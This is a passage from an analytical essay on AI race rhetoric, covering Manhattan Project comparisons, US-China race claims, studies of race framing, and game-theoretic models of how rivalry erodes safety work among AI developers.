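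The other leaders mostly choose different comparisons. Pillay (2025) collected several in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. Hassabis likens AI's effect on society to that of fire or electricity, and he has proposed institutions modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares AI to the industrial revolution. Amodei expects AI systems to resemble a new country of highly intelligent people.

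Amodei can make the argument about a rival without the Manhattan Project comparison. In 2025 he told an audience that building too fast risks humanity losing control, but that "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win". The belief in a race with China also extends beyond one man's sales technique. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Amodei and Altman both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

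Comparisons with the Apollo moon program come up mainly in policy debates. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that AI boosters invoke both Apollo and the Manhattan Project to make any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic. An essay in Lawfare recommends Apollo as the better template for a national AGI program, on the grounds that the Manhattan Project's aim was too narrow.

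### Size

Altman's comparison of size was far-fetched when he made it. In 2009, Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, which cost about $22 billion over five years, with Apollo, which cost about $98 billion over fourteen (both in 2008 dollars). Each program took about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year. That share would have been about $85 billion in 2019, when Microsoft had just agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

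Since then the industry has overtaken both programs. Pillay wrote in 2025 that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars that year on scaling up AI. Even $200 billion would have been over 0.6 percent of US GDP. The payments that Anthropic alone must make in the year after September 2026 exceed 0.2 percent of current GDP. These sums aren't quite comparable, because AI companies spend much of the money on data centers that serve paying customers, while the bomb had no customers and no investors expecting a return.

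### Ownership

The US government owned the Manhattan Project, and an army general ran it. Companies such as Chrysler and DuPont worked on it, as the South China Morning Post points out, but only as contractors. AI companies, by contrast, own their models. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, it was setting limits on how the military could use its technology, which no contractor could have done with the bomb.

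Even the government's own AI program depends on private owners. In late 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies to speed up scientific research. A South China Morning Post commentary describes the American state as having declined from owner to "a mere tenant". A critic at the legal commentary site CAFE objects that the Manhattan Project built a weapon the government owned, for a war Congress had declared, while the Genesis Mission has private partners whose commercial terms were still unsettled.

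The comparison with Oppenheimer is misleading for the same reason. He ran a laboratory, but the president and his advisers decided whether to build the bomb and whether to drop it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Pillay that some chief executives now face an "Oppenheimer moment", when the builders of a technology realize they are losing control of it. But Altman still decides when OpenAI releases a model. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) accuses Altman and Amodei of speaking as though they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. A leader who compares himself to Oppenheimer gives the same impression.

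Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. She argues that these leaders likewise make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, and she thinks the nuclear analogy is useful insofar as it draws attention to this. She grants that the harm would happen differently, through people who misuse a model after its release. Her broader aim is to give the government time to deal with such threats.

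Her comparison between an AI company leader and a president ordering a nuclear launch is loose. A company leader must deal with investors, staff and officials, and the US government twice held up new models in the summer of 2026. A president who decides to launch faces no such obstacles. But the two cases are close if the worry is that very few people make the decision and the public has no say in it.

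### Secrecy, purpose and danger

The Manhattan Project was secret, whereas AI companies sell access to their models to almost anyone. Gibbons quotes two writers in Foreign Affairs who point out that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that users can improve.

The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies got around the project's security. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Ord argues that even if an AI developer's security were as tight as the bomb project's, the important ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that the developer shouldn't leave its safety work until just before it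 reaches powerful AI, because it would then have little time to do it. In another work, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can also damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

The Manhattan Project set out to build one weapon, the atomic bomb, and reached its goal once the bomb worked. Hatz finds that scholars mostly decline to call the competition over AI an arms race because AI has uses across the whole economy. According to a critique in Lawfare, AI competition also has no finish line, unlike a race, since what one developer learns soon spreads to the others.

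The argument for urgency depends on whether the race has a finish line. If it doesn't, reaching AGI six months before a rival brings only six months of advantage, which is hardly worth risking a catastrophe. The case for hurrying is much stronger if the first country or company to reach AGI gains a permanent lead, for instance because its AI then improves itself faster than anyone else's. Transformer reports that this idea, called "decisive strategic advantage", became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT came out. The Manhattan Project is poor support for it, because the United States built the bomb first but kept its monopoly for only four years.

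Before the first nuclear test, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it couldn't. The comparison with AI fails here, which should worry developers, because no AI company has a theory that would let it do such a calculation for a new model. It has to rely on testing, and in a race, the time spent testing can put it behind its competitors.

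### Was the rival close?

Scientists who had fled Hitler's Europe urged the American government to start work on an atomic bomb because they thought Germany might be ahead. They had good reason to worry, but they were wrong. By 1942 the German authorities had decided against an all-out effort. The Allies found this out only in November 1944, when an intelligence team in newly captured Strasbourg read German physicists' papers and saw that Germany was far from building a bomb.

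The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no significant bomb program. Almost nobody else left, and in a 1985 essay Rotblat recalled that his colleagues most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

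Some of those who stayed had doubts. The physicist Leo Szilard organized a petition to restrict the bomb's use, and 70 scientists signed it in July 1945, but by then they had little influence over the decision.

People who start a project to beat a rival can thus keep it going after the rival has dropped out, because they have jobs and unfinished work and may have found a new enemy. OpenAI's founders set out to stop Google from winning. Their case differs from Rotblat's because Google is still competing, but an AI company might not slow down even if the competitor it fears turned out to be far behind.

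The rivalry between companies is close, but the one between countries is harder to judge. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people misread China's capabilities when they warn that slowing American AI would let China win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, although it actually had far fewer.

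Transformer's article questions China's aims as well as its capabilities. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a state-run AGI project would probably require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wire China also reports no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type AGI project.

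Public plans are weak evidence about secret projects, though. The published US budget in 1943, for example, did not reveal the Manhattan Project. The evidence about chips and money is stronger, because a government would struggle to hide buying and powering so much equipment. But that evidence concerns recent years, so it can't show what Altman knew or believed in 2017. No evidence of the project he described has emerged since.

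### How the language reached government

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top recommendation for the year. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the original project built. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports.

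Officials also talk about a race without mentioning the bomb. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Sputnik was the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957 to American dismay. The opening line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 places the United States in a race for "global dominance". In January 2026 the defense secretary signed a memo in which a sentence about computer systems begins "In the AI arms race". Singh (2026) observes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo gives no argument that such a race exists. Officials were by then assuming there was one when they decided what to buy.

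Company leaders certainly promoted the idea of an AI race with China, though it is unclear how much they caused it. Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese ones. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the national commission that in 2021 called for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the government's AI plan that year mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. These examples all come from a Transformer article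 whose author also wrote a paper on the subject with three colleagues, so the article argues a position and isn't meant to be neutral.

Governments, however, had their own reasons to see AI as a contest between nations. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council announced that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Defense officials also wanted larger budgets. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that the way to get anything done in Washington is to "attach the word China" to it. Officials who already think this way hardly need Altman to give them the idea, although they may welcome his comparison to the Manhattan Project.

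People have also used the same story to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues that because the United States is racing China, it should keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them to China. Both the Biden and Trump administrations spoke of a race, but Biden's mostly took the first position and Trump's has leaned toward the second. If people can use the race to justify whichever policy they already wanted, it probably has little effect on which policy they choose.

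Such talk is used more consistently to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this as an example of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use national security as a reason to give up safety rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models, set up a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website.

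Talk of a race gives politicians a respectable reason to oppose a rule, but many of them can resist it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. In 2025 lobbyists and advertisements invoked China to support a moratorium on state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill.

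Nuclear comparisons have also inspired proposals for restraint. Altman has suggested an international body to oversee AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it makes ambitious proposals respectable and provides warnings from past failures. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how, between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, because it saw the plan as a way to make US dominance permanent. A plan for AI that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

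### What studies of race talk have found

The best-known argument that such talk is itself dangerous comes from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. If people believe they are in a race, they may cut corners on safety and stop sharing information with the other side, whether or not the other side is racing. The paper argues this without experiments. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", and that the real race to AGI is among companies that are mostly American. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true.

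If American leaders say that China is racing, the US government could respond by restricting China's supply of chips and announcing that it intends to dominate, and Chinese officials may then decide that they can't risk being left behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this possibility seriously, but notes that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article, argues that the rhetoric about a race with China draws on old European and American fears of being overrun by China, and that treating the two countries as hostile civilizations makes cooperation harder to imagine.

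In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how common this language was in US news. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 news sources published from 2012 to 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames, or ways of presenting the subject, by searching for words typical of each. For example, an article counted as using the competition frame if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

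| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | a race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | a replacement for human labor | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | a source of great wealth | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 |

The competition frame was by far the most common of the four, but only 2.6 percent of the articles about AI used any of them. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. The search was also crude, since its terms included "competition" and "battle", and an article about a programming contest might have counted.

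In the study, about 30 percent of the competition frame's occurrences (509 of 1,702) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases. So a good deal of the race talk was publicity that organizations had written about themselves. But the chief executives mentioned most in articles using the four frames were Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Zuckerberg. The list didn't include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who took up a way of talking that was already common before ChatGPT made them famous.

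Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words of speech from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. He found that industry speakers very consistently describe AI as a race, while campaigners and academics switch between metaphors. He takes this consistency as a sign of strategy, but it could equally be that people who work in a competitive industry find it natural to call it a race.

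One of Stone's examples is Amodei's testimony to a Senate committee. Amodei gave the race between companies to be first as a reason for safety checks, saying that "testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints". Stone would reply that even this argument takes the race for granted and leaves only its rules open to debate, but a senator persuaded by Amodei would have voted for more regulation.

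Stone cites a Stanford experiment as evidence that metaphors change minds. About 500 people read crime reports with identical statistics, some describing crime as a beast and others as a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely to favor police and prisons, while readers of the virus version were more likely to favor social reform. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and the experiment tested metaphors for crime, not for AI.

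An experiment on AI itself found weaker effects. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes part of a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. Others also read one of three short news articles:

- a call to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official
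- a warning that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Participants then said how much they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, while the call to stay ahead of China had little effect.

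So a warning from a company leader moved opinion toward restraint, and a patriotic appeal hardly moved it. These findings are tentative, because the articles differed in both speaker and message, and the same warning from Hawking had no clear effect. Every participant also read about an arms race at the start, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned one. It measured support for military spending and cooperation, but didn't ask about the speed of AI development or safety rules.

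Recent polls suggest that the public accepts the AI race but doesn't share the industry's view that winning it matters more than stricter rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports views broadly in line with the White House's framing. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters asked to choose in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with a similar result, though it was paid for by a coalition of artists' groups that wants tighter rules on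 AI.

Years of talk about an AI race are therefore more likely to have swayed officials than voters, if they have swayed anyone, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on how this framing affects officials.

### The reply that the race is real

Company leaders can answer that they describe AI development as a race because it is one. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Companies would keep competing without such rhetoric. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told Pillay that AI teams have several times had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. OpenAI's founders also wrote about racing DeepMind in private emails, where they were not trying to persuade the public.

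This is convincing about the companies but less convincing about China. There is little evidence that China is rushing to build AGI, and the people who warn that it is often want something from the government. Still, DeepSeek's model showed that a Chinese company could compete with American ones, and it is not foolish for a leader to worry about where China will be in five years.

What people say about a race can speed it up, even when the race is real. How hard a company or country competes depends partly on how close it thinks its rival is and how much it thinks first place is worth, and formal models of AI races include such beliefs. Outsiders have little information except what the leaders tell them. For example, Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project, a claim that would have changed the right policy if it had been true.

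Researchers could test whether leaders are describing a race or trying to persuade by comparing the dates of their public statements and lobbying documents with the dates of model releases and votes. If they are describing a race, they should talk about China more when Chinese models catch up and less when they fall behind. Talk meant to persuade should increase when a bill or a government contract is pending, whatever Chinese companies are doing. The 2017 episode and the campaign against SB 1047 look like persuasion. The burst of statements after DeepSeek's release looks more like a response to events, although opponents of regulation were quick to use it. These are only a few well-known cases, and a systematic count might show a different pattern.

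An experiment could test Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about rhetoric by giving officials or company staff the same facts about a competitor, using the word "race" with only half of the participants, and asking everyone how much testing they would require before a release. If the two groups gave the same answer, the case for that concern would be much weaker.

Evidence from China would be the most useful for testing the claim that talk of an arms race could help cause one. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out, and she heard a Chinese participant say that its opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is a single remark, and some evidence points the other way. Liu and Widder report that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue a dialogue on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, so years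 of talk about an arms race had not stopped the two governments from discussing AI.

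## How could rivalry between leaders make AI development less safe?

Formal models of AI races represent leaders' motives and their beliefs about rivals as numbers. The models can show which beliefs and motives would lead a company to cut its safety work, and how sensitive the result is to each, but they can't show how leaders actually behave.

### How much a team minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

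A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *e* is also the largest chance of disaster a team would accept to win rather than let a rival win safely.

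Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the front-runner ahead by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

- It can let the front-runner win. The AI is safe with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To make up the gap it must lower its safety to just under *s* − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

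The runner-up stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *se* ≤ Δ. The front-runner can therefore afford a safety level of

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up gets 0.3 by staying behind and about 0.4 by overtaking, so it overtakes. The front-runner then lowers its own safety to retake the lead, and they keep undercutting each other until the front-runner's safety reaches 0.4, where the runner-up gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to go further. The level of enmity determines where this race to the bottom stops.

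In all three rows of the table, the teams' skills and the gap between them are the same, and only the teams' feelings about losing differ. In the model, these feelings represent both personal hostility and the wish to be first. OpenAI's founders had high enmity toward DeepMind because they feared what Hassabis would do with an AI that worked. A leader who bears no grudge but badly wants to be the one who built it also has high enmity. Believing that a rival is careless doesn't count as enmity, which concerns only how a team feels about a rival's safe victory.

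Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same level of enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity appears in the calculation above. The front-runner always prefers to win because it can do so more safely than the runner-up could. So a leading company can take more precautions and still win if its competitors come to mind losing to it less, but thinking more kindly of them doesn't have this effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

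### Knowing more about rivals, and having more of them

In the full model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the winner and cutting corners gains a team little. When *µ* is close to 0, every team drops its precautions altogether. With *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
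| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case compared, development is safest when teams do not know where they stand in the race. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that does not know its position may be comfortably ahead and would then be taking the risk unnecessarily.

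Adding teams raises the risk in all of these cases, though it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. Reducing enmity also helps less when there are more teams. Halving it cuts the risk by 25 percentage points with two fully informed teams but by only 16 with five, because with more teams, another team is usually close behind the leader.

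### Impatience, harm to others and the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) splits the pressure to race into parts. Gan models three companies that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Slower research leaves more time for safety work before each new level of capability. With research at full speed, the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period add up to 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

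How many points must one more month of delay remove before a company accepts it? If a single rule bound all three companies, the best rule for the industry would accept a month for 0.25 points. A racing company holds out for 8.3:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, since later profits are worth less than earlier ones.
- Harm borne by others accounts for 0.5. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only its own loss.
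- The contest accounts for 7.5. A head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize that one of the three would win anyway.

In symbols, with *N* companies, the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is impatience (0.25 percent a month), *κ* is how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of what the companies would be worth at the end. Gan sets *π* at one half. The value of *κ* gives a company a year ahead of a rival 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning the prize.

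A leader's ambitions and beliefs could change several of these terms. Someone content to run one successful AI company among several would act as if *π* were small. Someone who thinks customers will switch to whichever model is best, whoever had it first, would act as if *κ* were small. This is how the outcome changes if all three leaders change together:

| | Points required for a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
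| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing as assumed | 8.3 | 75% |
| Being first matters half as much | 4.5 | 49% |
| Each company also counts the harm it does to the others | 2.75 | 33% |
| Being first brings no prize | 0.75 | 12% |
| One rule binds everyone | 0.25 | 6% |

Ordinary impatience hardly matters. Halving it would lower the hurdle only from 8.3 to 7.9.

If a single leader decides to slow their company to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring.

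These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 percent, which lowers the racing hurdle to 1.7 points. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing depends on whether one removes the contest before or after removing the harm borne by others. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65 percent in the main scenario and 44 percent in the milder one.

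Gan's model can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of leaders' impatience. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to explain that share rather than measuring it. Impatience would explain that share equally well. If leaders discounted the future by 2.75 percent a month (about a third a year) instead of 0.25 percent, they would require the same 8.3 points even with no prize.

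Another of Gan's results is relevant to OpenAI's original ideal of openness. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Racing at an expected loss

Some leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how this can be rational. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*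 that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it safely, but building it carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 500. The expected gain is 80 and the expected loss is 100, so a company acting alone would expect to lose 20 and would not build it. If the company is sure that a rival will build AGI regardless, it still expects to lose 100 by staying out. Competing with an even chance of winning gives it an expected gain of 40, which reduces its expected loss to 60, so it competes.

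The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether the company competes or not, so fear of catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. A leader who valued winning at 20 instead of 100 would still join the race. The decision depends on the belief that the rival will go ahead regardless, which is the first step of the inevitability argument. That belief could be wrong here, because the rival would also get −20 by building alone and would do better to stop. So two companies could be racing only because each thinks the other can't be stopped.

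Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. A leader who badly wants to be first would presumably have a similar effect, since a more valuable first place makes speed more attractive. If a company can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety.

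In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines the danger to everyone. The danger is greatest with two rivals, provided that they value victory much less than survival, because a small loosening is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. Mergers that reduce the number of competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend, could therefore backfire if they left two evenly matched large companies.

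The character of individual leaders matters more in Polborn's model than in any of the others. Any player stricter about safety than the loosest one can relax to that level without adding to the danger, so all of them end up equally loose. How loose they become depends only on the player who values victory most, so four cautious leaders and one reckless one end up as loose as five reckless ones would. When victory is worth little compared with survival, doubling its value to that one player nearly doubles the danger he will accept for a small competitive gain.

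Polborn illustrates this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Compton recalled thinking it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which amounts to giving victory no value. He later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million.

Rivalry can push companies into unsafe development even when a disaster would harm only the company that cut corners. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model this case in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, if cutting corners makes a company 50 percent faster and the chance of a ruinous failure is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play spreads because companies copy whoever is doing well. This happens when the race is short and the final prize is much larger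 than the income along the way. A leader's belief that AGI is close can therefore be dangerous in itself.

### When rivals could hold back together

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Other leaders voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government making them. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

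The table below applies their formulas to a simple case in which the danger is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. Each figure is a company's expected future profit, in arbitrary units.

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | A gets 40.0, B gets 40.0 | A gets 25.6, B gets 41.7 |
| **A races** | A gets 41.7, B gets 25.6 | A gets 34.5, B gets 34.5 |

If the companies had to choose once and for all, both would race, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But they can watch each other and change speed at any time. If B starts racing as soon as A does, A ends up with 34.5, less than the 41.7 it would have got by continuing to pace. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A believable promise from a leader might therefore move both companies from one outcome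 to the other.

Whether the companies have this choice depends on how dangerous AI is. If the danger is constant, pacing can last only if the rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and permanent racing is stable only if the rate is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast a rival's progress lowers them. The table uses *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Its disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them.

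A leader who wants progress for its own sake acts as if *α* were higher. Raising *α* from 2 to 3 lifts the lower limit to 1, which is above the disaster rate, and pacing breaks down. Concern for the public has the opposite effect, because the companies in the model care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. The closest measure of enmity is *β*, which reflects how much each company suffers from the other's progress. Surprisingly, raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 halves the lower limit to 0.25, so companies could pace at lower levels of danger, because they gain less by racing together when each suffers more from the other's progress.

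Pacing requires companies to see what their rivals are doing, but AI companies keep their newest models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, who could report what the company has built. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, more information made things worse. His teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more afraid of losing, whereas companies that choose repeatedly can use the same information to reward restraint.

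To stop racing, rival leaders also need to trust each other. In January 2026, when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, he answered, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange. In part of it, two companies each suspect that the other may never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, and when it is high, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can even do harm, because each company then waits for the other to stop first. Amodei's reported distrust of Altman could therefore be dangerous even if it is unfair, because each company's choice depends on what it believes about the other.

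Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- Companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating on the others.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

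Each condition after the first corresponds to a figure in the table above. Suppose A can't change its choice later, and B will race if A does. Racing gives A 34.5 for certain. Pacing gives it 40 if B also paces and 25.6 if B doesn't, so A must be about 62 percent sure that B will pace for pacing to be worthwhile. If A could instead change course fast enough to get 34 after B broke its word, it would need to be only about 8 percent sure. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust can achieve as much as building trust, and it may be easier for leaders who dislike each other.

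Askell and colleagues propose that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on safety problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who keep to high standards. Leaders could do most of this without a new law. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary measures work over the long term.

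### What the models leave out

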